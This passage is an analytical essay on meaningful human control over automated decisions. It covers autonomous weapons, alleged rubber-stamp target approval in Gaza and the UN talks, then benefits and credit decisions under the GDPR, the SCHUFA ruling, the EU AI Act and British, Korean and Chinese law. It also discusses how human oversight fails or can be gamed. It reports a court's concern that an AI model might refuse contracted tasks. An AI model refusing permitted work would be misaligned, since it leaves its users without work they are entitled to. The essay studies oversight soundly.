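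The directive also treats a system more leniently if a human is in the loop. A weapon that attacks only targets selected by an operator counts as semi-autonomous and generally does not need the senior review. The directive does not cover software that is not itself a weapon, which probably includes a program that recommends targets for officers to approve. An officer who approves whatever the program recommends may therefore remove the need for a review without adding any judgement.

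### The case for machines without fear

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he compares robots with how soldiers actually behave. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians, such as by hitting them or needlessly destroying their property. Fewer than half agreed that all civilians deserve dignity and respect. Troops who reported a lot of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians.

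A robot does not act out of anger. It also has no life to protect, so it can wait to be fired upon before it fires, whereas a frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that fails to slow down. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, because they believed it was a fighter descending towards them. The ship's computers showed that the aircraft was climbing.

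Arkin designed what he calls an ethical governor, a program that would compare each proposed shot with encoded rules and block any shot that broke them. He expects machines to be imperfect but to break the law less often than people, and he does not claim that they can do so already. In 2013 he supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they met this standard, but opposed a permanent ban, because he thinks there may be a moral duty to use machines that would spare more civilians.

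He compares averages, which leaves out how errors spread. Suppose soldiers wrongly fire on 4 cars in every 1,000 and a robot on 1. The robot is better on average, but every robot with the same software may misread the same thing, such as a farmer carrying a long tool. A soldier who makes that mistake can learn from it or get a warning over the radio, while a thousand identical robots could all make it on the same morning. An army would need to be able to stop them all quickly, which is a reason to have people on the loop even if nobody approves each shot.

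### The case for a person who understands the decision

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that people have a duty not to let machines decide to kill. The laws of war allow an attack only if it is necessary, distinguishes fighters from civilians, and does not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its military value. Asaro argues that measurement cannot settle whether an attack meets these conditions. To decide whether destroying a bridge is worth the lives of the family living beside it, someone has to understand what those lives are worth and be able to justify taking them.

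On this view, a machine can apply a rule about proportionality without recognising that it is deciding whether someone dies. Asaro compares killing in war to a trial, where an accurate verdict is not enough unless someone with the authority to judge has considered the case. A killing that no person has considered is therefore arbitrary, even if the victim was a lawful target. The argument resembles the one for role-reversible judges, but it requires only that the decision-maker understand what is at stake, not that they could face the same fate.

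Understanding can also lead someone to spare a person they could lawfully kill. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running half dressed and holding up his trousers. He did not fire, because he saw the man as a fellow creature rather than a fascist. Arkin's governor would have allowed the shot, because it would block only unlawful ones. But soldiers' feelings have also led to massacres, and nobody knows whether compassion saves more people in war than anger and fear kill.

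Arkin can say that a soldier's capacity to understand death does little for a civilian whom the soldier shoots in a panic. Asaro answers that we need not choose between an unaided soldier and a machine acting alone, because the sensors and software that would make a robot careful could advise a person instead. The pooled experiments give some reason to doubt that the advised soldier would be more accurate than the machine alone. Asaro could accept lower accuracy because he thinks other things matter too, but someone who shares Arkin's aim of saving the most civilians could not.

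### Twenty seconds for each target

Military officers already approve suggestions made by computers. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They alleged that a system called Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point listed up to 37,000 as suspected militants. A check of several hundred names reportedly found that about 10% were wrong.

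According to these officers, they spent about 20 seconds on each person on the list before approving them. They mainly checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women fighters. They did not have to examine the intelligence that led to the score. One said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The Israeli army rejected this account in a statement to the *Guardian* and denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It added that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition.

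The army's use of software to help produce targets is well established, because the army itself had publicised another system, the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites. The 20 seconds, the error rate and the length of the list rest on the officers' accounts. The *Guardian* got the same officers' testimony from Abraham, so its article is not independent confirmation. Both sides' claims about checking could be true if the rules required a proper examination and officers under pressure didn't carry one out.

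If the officers are right, the approval could have caught very few mistakes. Suppose the system lists 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 5 of those 100 are women. Checking each target's sex would remove those 5 and leave the other 95. An approver would need to see the underlying intelligence to notice that a man had the same name as a militant or had recently acquired a militant's old phone.

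The time available to check each name depended partly on how many officers were assigned to the work. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At 20 minutes per name, 50 officers would need about six weeks. An army at war may need those 50 officers for other work, but where to assign them depends on how much the army values checking, and the approving officer doesn't make that decision.

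People other than the approver also make most of the decisions that determine who dies. Someone chooses the cut-off score above which a person becomes a target. Suppose 2,000 people score above a high cut-off and 5% of them are not militants, while 10,000 score above a lower one and 15% of them are not. Lowering the cut-off raises the number of wrongly listed people from 100 to 1,500 before any approver opens a file. The officers also alleged that commanders had set in advance how many civilian deaths were acceptable when killing a junior militant. The army replied that it assesses the expected harm and military advantage of each strike individually.

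An approver in this position has no more say over the scoring than the Polish clerks had, but would be a moral crumple zone if a strike proved to be a mistake. Blaming the approver would fill the responsibility gap only formally.

### Missiles that leave no time to ask

Some weapons have fired without a person approving each shot for decades, with little objection. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has protected American warships since around 1980, can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last two kilometres to the ship in less than seven seconds, and one flying three times as fast does so in just over two. A sailor could not read a recommendation, assess it and approve it in that time.

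People still decide when to switch the gun to automatic, and they do so where almost anything approaching at that speed is a threat. Many supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt from the senior review in Directive 3000.09 if they target objects and not people.

Defence systems can also make grave errors, and a human in the loop may not stop them. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile aimed at the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired. A British inquiry found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. It also found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its course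 changed.

A minute gave the crew far more time than two seconds would have, but it was of little use because they had been trained not to doubt the machine. The inquiry's findings point to improvements that could have been made beforehand, such as stricter criteria for classifying a missile and better crew training.

The case for speed is much weaker when the targets are people on a list. A missile arrives in seconds, but an analyst usually has time to read the file on a suspect who goes home every evening. Some targets fall between these cases, such as a mobile rocket launcher that will drive away within minutes. Armies also want speed more generally, so that they can act before the enemy responds. This pressure has no natural limit, because when one side decides faster, the other has a reason to cut its own checks.

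### The UN draft

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The *Rolling text* (2025), one draft of a possible text by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States had objected to that phrase. American delegates said that it was new, that the laws of war did not require it, and that states understood such terms differently, according to the *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group.

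The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explained that people planning an attack have chosen the targets if they pick out a particular enemy formation. If they instead give the weapon a category, such as tanks, and it determines which objects to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous. By this definition, a program that only recommends people as targets for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon, however quickly the officer approves them.

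The report calls for "control and human judgment" instead of the earlier phrase. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked the group to put "human" before both nouns. According to another United Nations transcript, the Greek delegate also preferred the old wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that people exercise the control. However, they may do so "directly or indirectly", including through measures taken before anyone uses the weapon. Turkey's delegate said for the record that the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. The result is closer to the American directive than to Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks.

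Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and other states weakened the text further. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Roff and Moyes had treated predictability and reliability as central to meaningful control, because an operator who cannot predict a weapon's behaviour has little basis for deciding to launch it.

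In October, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for negotiations on rules. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons*, 2026). But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Its review conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make the rules binding (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The experts may still recommend a binding protocol (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

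Even opponents of a treaty accept a role for human control. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate called human control important for obeying the laws of war. He said that states should decide for themselves what form it takes, that existing law is sufficient, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Austria's delegate replied that the time for discussion had passed and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. Almost everyone at the talks therefore endorses human control, but they disagree about whether anyone outside a state's own armed forces may define it.

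### American policy and the AI companies

American military doctrine is moving from human approval towards human supervision. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its principles for choosing targets, without announcing the change. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the document describes today's systems as having a human in the loop who initiates actions, and future ones as having AI initiate them "with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require fully autonomous systems, but acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.

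A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The statement describes current practice and leaves the department to decide which decisions are critical. The rules may change. A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners had received their first deadlines by early December.

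The Pentagon wanted to use Claude models from Anthropic, one of its suppliers, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not lift its bans on using them for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of citizens. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that Anthropic argued current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions safely, while the Pentagon argued that private companies should not dictate how the military operates. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, which restricted it from certain military contracts.

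The courts have split on that designation. In the summer, a federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different rule, as the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract, though it did not doubt the company's good intentions.

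Neither court decided whether a person should approve lethal force. Unlike Asaro's argument, Anthropic's argument about reliability would no longer apply if a model were reliable enough. The Pentagon's argument is about authority, and would apply even if Anthropic were right about the technology. A company's restrictions can stop a careless use that no officer would have questioned, but voters did not choose the company and cannot remove it.

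### Speed, accuracy, responsibility and dignity

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing the rest to target only objects that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026). Guns that shoot down missiles could still be used, since destroying a missile violates nobody's dignity and speed matters most in that task. The ban would apply where Asaro's objection is strongest and where weapons have the most trouble distinguishing fighters from civilians or from fighters trying to surrender.

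Arkin's supporters would object that such a ban might lead to more civilian deaths if machines became better than soldiers at making those distinctions. An army could test part of this claim without harming anyone, by using recorded cases in which investigators later established who the target was. It would compare the machine alone with officers who had 20 seconds per case and officers who had 20 minutes and access to the intelligence. This would show how much accuracy the army loses by deciding quickly, and whether the officers improve on the machine's accuracy. Old cases cannot reproduce an enemy trying to deceive the machine, so the test would probably overstate how accurate the machine is.

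Responsibility depends more on records and rules than on accuracy. A state could require a log of who set the cut-off, what the approver saw and how long they took, so that investigators could hold the people who made the important choices responsible. Armies have reasons to keep such logs secret, but unless outsiders can see them, the public cannot tell whether an approver reviewed a decision carefully or approved it without checking.

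Asaro objects to killings that nobody has properly considered, even when the target is correct, so no test would change his mind. His argument applies almost as strongly to a 20-second approval as to a fully autonomous strike, because an officer who knows only that the target is a man has not weighed that man's life against anything. A treaty that required a human to approve every strike, without specifying what the human must know, would permit such approvals.

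## What makes human control meaningful in civil decisions

A benefits office can also have a person approve every decision without giving that person control over any of them. Philosophers and lawyers have tried to define what the approver would need to have control, and have borrowed the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate about weapons.

In a hypothetical housing benefit office, a system reads each claim and recommends that a caseworker grant or refuse it. She has 200 files a day, which gives her 135 seconds for each in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. Her screen shows the recommendation, a risk score and a few reason codes, but the claimant's letters and bank statements are in another program. If she overrides the system, she must spend ten minutes writing a report. Her supervisor receives a monthly count of her completed files and overrides. In the real cases, the Polish clerks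 had as little time and the Dutch officials had as little evidence.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that we are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is our own. For example, someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a good reason to go out and help an injured stranger, but the fear stops him from acting on it. The paper treats the officials, the software and the institution around them as one such process, and sets two conditions for it.

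A system meets the condition they call tracking if it responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that different reasons or facts would have changed its behaviour. They illustrate a failure with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A benefits model that flags fraud mainly by district could look just as accurate and still wrongly flag an honest family that moved to a district it associates with fraud.

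An agency can check whether a recommendation depends on the relevant facts by editing old files. The recommendation should change if the claimant loses her job, but not if only her address changes within an area where the same rules apply.

The reasons a system must respond to need not be the caseworker's. A self-driving car should follow the traffic laws whatever its owner thinks, and a benefits system can satisfy tracking by following the statute. A system can also satisfy tracking while serving a bad aim. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The commander is in control of the weapon and therefore guilty. Similarly, a government that set out to refuse as many claims as possible could be fully in control of a cruel system.

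Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the engineers who built the benefits model know that it does badly with irregular incomes, but assume the office will deal with that. The office's director accepts responsibility for the system, but believes it works equally well for everyone. No single person then meets the condition, even though nobody has been dishonest.

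People can be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver who can no longer control the car is responsible because he chose to drink, and a director may be responsible today for a contract she signed two years ago. Operators also have a duty to find out beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers must make that reasonably easy to find out. A caseworker can hardly find out if the contract for a model keeps its test results secret.

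Neither condition requires a human in the loop. If the system followed the statute on simple claims and the director understood its limits, those claims could be under meaningful human control without a caseworker. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also suggest changing the surroundings to suit the machine, such as giving a separate lane to self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. The office could similarly keep claims with irregular incomes out of the system.

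### What the reviewer needs

If an office does rely on a reviewer, it needs to know whether that particular person can do the job. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have:

- causal power, meaning that they can change what the system does or what follows from it;
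- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation, including which action would avert the risk;
- self-control, meaning that they can decide on an action and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests.

On their account, a person is morally responsible for the result if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A caseworker who lacks any of these is therefore not morally responsible for the error she missed, even if she signed the decision. An employer who blames her anyway puts her in a moral crumple zone.

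| Condition | In the caseworker's office | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | The model uses last year's income, so it misses a job lost last week | Not for recent changes |
| Tracing | The engineers know the model's limits and the director answers for it | No |
| Causal power | Her overrides take effect | Yes, at a price |
| Epistemic access | The evidence is in another program and she has 135 seconds | No |
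| Self-control | She has to stay attentive through 200 similar files | Doubtful |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to be fair, but her supervisor counts files | Under strain |

Her power to override is real. If her supervisor routinely reversed her overrides, that power would be what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, like a stop button that doesn't work. But using it slows her down. Suppose 10 of the 200 recommendations are wrong. If she caught all ten, she would spend 100 minutes writing reports and finish only about 155 files that day, so she would look like a slow worker even though she had reviewed perfectly.

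The four conditions are useful because fixing only one may achieve nothing. With 100 files a day, she would have four and a half minutes for each, but she still wouldn't see last week's dismissal letter unless she opened the other program. If the letter were on her screen but she still had only 135 seconds to decide, she might not read it. Her intentions are hardest to fix because her two roles conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict in a manager who must correct a hiring system's unfairness but also invite only the candidates it ranks best. Faas and colleagues add that designers cannot give people good intentions, but can make them more likely by making the work satisfying.

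Taking away a reviewer's choice may also weaken their sense of responsibility. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one. This does not show that people with a choice would prevent more crashes.

More control can reduce accuracy, however. Sterz and colleagues describe a design in which the system proposes a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the right one. If the set has one answer, the system uses it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people and the system were more accurate together when the person could choose only from the set. But with a 95% probability, the right answer is missing from the set in up to 5 cases in 100, and the person cannot supply it. Letting the caseworker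 go outside the set would restore her causal power but probably cause some wrong overrides.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words like "sufficient" vague, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. An office can therefore use their account to find out what its oversight is missing, but not to decide how much knowledge or power is enough.

### When a score is already the decision

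European law uses a cruder distinction. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions only if they are solely automated. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. It must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a caseworker approves each decision, the office can say that none is solely automated.

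The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that argument harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase any that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and explained its method in general terms. Citing trade secrecy, it refused to disclose what went into the score or how much each factor counted, and added that its clients made the actual decisions.

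The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer's loan when the score was low. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on this description, so the result could differ for a lender that gives scores less weight.

The court mainly worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not do so because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the company that has the information. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects.

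The ruling would closely fit the housing office's case if the office bought its scores from an outside company and refused nearly everyone with a bad one. If the office ran its own model, there would be no third party and no such gap, so the question would be whether the caseworker's approval is real involvement. Under guidelines adopted by the EU's data protection authorities in 2018, a "token gesture" does not count, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't set a measure of the review's quality, but a caseworker who never opens the bank statements would probably not meet them.

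How often people follow a score is ambiguous evidence, like the Polish clerks' low refusal rate, but using it doesn't require proof of what the lender's staff were thinking. It also directs attention to the decisions that hurt people. Suppose the housing system recommends granting 160 of the day's claims and refusing 40, and the caseworker overrides 4 of the 200 recommendations, or 2%. If all four overrides turned a grant into a refusal, she followed every recommendation to refuse, and the people who were refused got no benefit from her discretion.

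### Article 14, duty by duty

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the system as well as the decision. It treats some uses as high-risk, including deciding who qualifies for public benefits and scoring people's credit. Under Article 14, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They either build the necessary measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer, here the housing office, to take. These measures must enable the overseer to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

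| The overseer must be able to | For the caseworker, this could mean |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that it does badly with irregular incomes, and noticing if refusals double in a week |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Knowing that she may come to trust it too much |
| Interpret its output correctly | Knowing whether a risk score of 80 means an 80% chance of fraud or only a high rank |
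| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Granting a claim that it recommended refusing |
| Intervene, or stop it safely | Halting its refusals when something is clearly wrong |

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

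Sterz and colleagues compared their own conditions with Article 14, as approved by the European Parliament. The powers to override and stop the system correspond to causal power, and the duties about understanding it correspond to epistemic access. Little in the article corresponds directly to fitting intentions. They also noted that the article's list mentions the system's output but not its input. This omission matters in the housing office, where the caseworker could interpret the score correctly without knowing that it was based on last year's income.

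The duty about automation bias is also weak, since the evidence discussed earlier suggests that knowing about the bias does not prevent it. Article 14 sets no maximum caseload, although a court could decide that "support" in Article 26 includes enough time. European standards bodies are supposed to supply more detail, but following their standards only creates a presumption of compliance, so courts may still have to decide what effective oversight is.

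A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems such as benefits and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 14 describes what the person overseeing the system must be able to do, and the Act carries heavy fines, so McClune (2026) goes too far in complaining, in the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, that nobody says how exactly to provide a competent human or how to enforce the requirement. But an office cannot use the Act to work out whether 200 files a day is too many.

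### Britain, South Korea and China

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with new rules, in force since February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation which arrangements count as meaningful. The Act allows many more automated decisions than before and keeps the stricter limits mainly for sensitive data, such as health data. An organisation that makes a significant automated decision must tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

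These safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. A claimant refused by a machine alone therefore has a right to human intervention, but one whose file was reviewed by a hurried caseworker may have no such right under these rules. This gives an office a reason to describe its reviewers' involvement as meaningful even if they change nothing.

In its September 2026 report, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for stronger safeguards than the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee says the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view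 in the time available. This matters for the housing office, where even a well-informed caseworker would lose time by disagreeing with the system.

Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* summarises evidence to the committee that people often don't know that AI played a part in a decision or that they can challenge its use. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls for a new law and a single regulator. Britain's data protection regulator, however, told the committee that the challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The recommendations are not law. The government's reply was due by 14 November, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*.

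Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act lets people refuse a decision by a "fully automated system" that significantly affects their rights or duties, or ask for an explanation. The organisation must then normally drop the decision, have a person reconsider it, or explain it. People cannot refuse a decision based on consent, a legal requirement or a contract.

Automatic decisions by Korean public authorities fall under Article 20 of the General Act on Public Administration instead. An authority may fully automate a decision only if a statute allows it, and never if the decision involves discretion. Korea could therefore automate a fixed payment that depends on age and income, but not a hardship payment that an official may grant or withhold. This rule resembles Huq's view that machines should not make decisions when no measurable outcome captures what matters. However,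 the rule doesn't stop an official from approving every recommendation on hardship payments without reading it. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, adds a general duty to provide "human management and supervision" of high-impact AI, which includes systems that determine eligibility for public services.

China's Personal Information Protection Law has a similar threshold. Under Article 24, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects their rights and interests, and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means. Article 55 requires an impact assessment before an organisation uses personal data to make automated decisions. In both countries, the right of refusal depends on the person knowing about the decision and objecting, unlike the European prohibition as the CJEU interprets it. In all four legal systems, a caseworker's signature can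 exempt a decision from the strictest rules, so someone has to check how far the caseworker actually reviewed it.

### Tests that an outsider could run

The time spent on each file is the easiest thing to measure. It can rule out a careful review but cannot confirm one, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. An average can also mislead. The caseworker might pass 180 files in 30 seconds each and spend 18 minutes on each of the other 20. She may be using her time well if she chose those 20 because something looked wrong, but not if they were just the longest files. An auditor should therefore look at how the times vary and compare them with how long an official takes to decide a similar claim without the system.

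Independent evidence means evidence other than the system's own output. Office software can record whether the caseworker opened the bank statements before she decided, and for a sample of files, an auditor can ask her which facts she based her decision on. These checks matter because, as Sterz and colleagues point out, people who see a high risk score tend to notice whatever supports it. Reviewers can also avoid forming their own view by having AI do the review. McClune cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

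Authority to refuse is harder to see in a log. An auditor could look at how many overrides supervisors reversed, whether those overrides had been right, and what happened to the reviewers who overrode most often. The office could also require the same paperwork for agreeing as for overriding. If the caseworker wrote a 30-second note on each of the 200 files, she would spend 100 minutes a day on notes, the same time she would spend on ten long override reports. Agreeing would then no longer save her time, though her notes on accepted files may soon become formulaic.

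Override rates attract attention because they are simple, but they need an audit to mean anything. Suppose again that 10 of the day's 200 recommendations are wrong and that she overrides 4:

| Of her 4 overrides | Right before review | Right after review |
|---|---|---|
| 3 correct an error, 1 spoils a good output | 190 | 192 |
| 1 corrects an error, 3 spoil good outputs | 190 | 188 |

Her override rate is 2% in both cases, but she improves the results in one and worsens them in the other. The rate is more informative when compared with changes in the system's errors. If the system starts using outdated records and its errors double, a reviewer who still overrides exactly 2% of outputs is probably not checking them. A target for overrides would remove this information, because reviewers would change outputs to meet it.

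Planted errors measure the catch rate directly and can also show which condition has failed. The office might plant 50 errors that are visible on the caseworker's summary screen and 50 that are visible only in the claimant's documents. If she catches 40 of the 50 on the screen and only 5 of the others, she is attentive but lacks epistemic access, which her overall rate of 45% would not reveal. Showing her the documents would help more than telling her to concentrate. She must have her normal workload during the test, since almost anyone can review 20 files well.

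The appeals process needs its own test because it also protects people from the reviewer's mistakes. If an office refuses 1,000 people, three appeal and all three win, the process may be fair but is probably hard to find. An outsider could phone 50 refused claimants and ask whether they knew that a system had recommended the refusal, why it had done so and how to challenge it. They could also pick 20 refusals at random and ask the office to explain each one. If the office could not, it would be in the position of the lender in the SCHUFA case. The person who hears an appeal should be able to consider new evidence and should not see the original score until they have formed a view. When an appeal succeeds, the office should also check whether the same fault affected other people.

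### Passing on paper

An office could pass such tests without improving its decisions. It could set a minimum time per file, which would keep files open longer without anyone reading them, or make the caseworker click through the bank statements. It could adopt a policy against penalising overrides and still promote the people who finish the most files. Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors, and an appeals form can be on a page nobody visits. Article 14 has the same problem. It requires providers to make effective oversight possible, but an office can document training, a manual and a stop button without knowing whether anyone has ever caught an error.

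The best reply is to require an office to prove that its oversight works before relying on it. Green's proposal for agencies, described earlier, already includes such a requirement. For the housing office, the rule could be that reviewers count as a safeguard only after a trial shows that they reduce harm at the caseload they will actually have. Reviewers would then gain little by faking diligence, because leaving a file open does not correct the errors in it.

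The trial need not be very expensive. An outside auditor could choose 2,000 past claims, and experienced officials could spend 12 minutes on each to establish the right answer. Their review would take 400 hours, or about 53 working days for one official, in an office where a single caseworker passes about 44,000 files a year. The office would run the claims through the system and give them to its caseworkers among their ordinary files, but decisions on the trial claims would not take effect. If 5% of the system's recommendations were wrong, the sample would contain about 100 errors, enough to measure the share that caseworkers catch to within about 10 percentage points.

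Offices could also try to game this trial by picking their best staff or warning them about it. The auditor should therefore choose the caseworkers and repeat the trial without notice once the system is in use and after every major upgrade. Like planted errors, the trial would miss unforeseen failures. Good results would also not replace the right to contest a decision, because a claimant whom the office rightly refuses is still owed a reason and a chance to answer it.

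If the caseworkers failed the trial, the office could give them fewer files or better evidence and try again. It could also admit that the system makes the decisions. In Europe it would then need a legal basis for automated decisions, and in both Europe and Britain it would have to offer refused claimants a human review. That review could help a claimant who has a dismissal letter from last week more than 135 seconds of a caseworker's time would.
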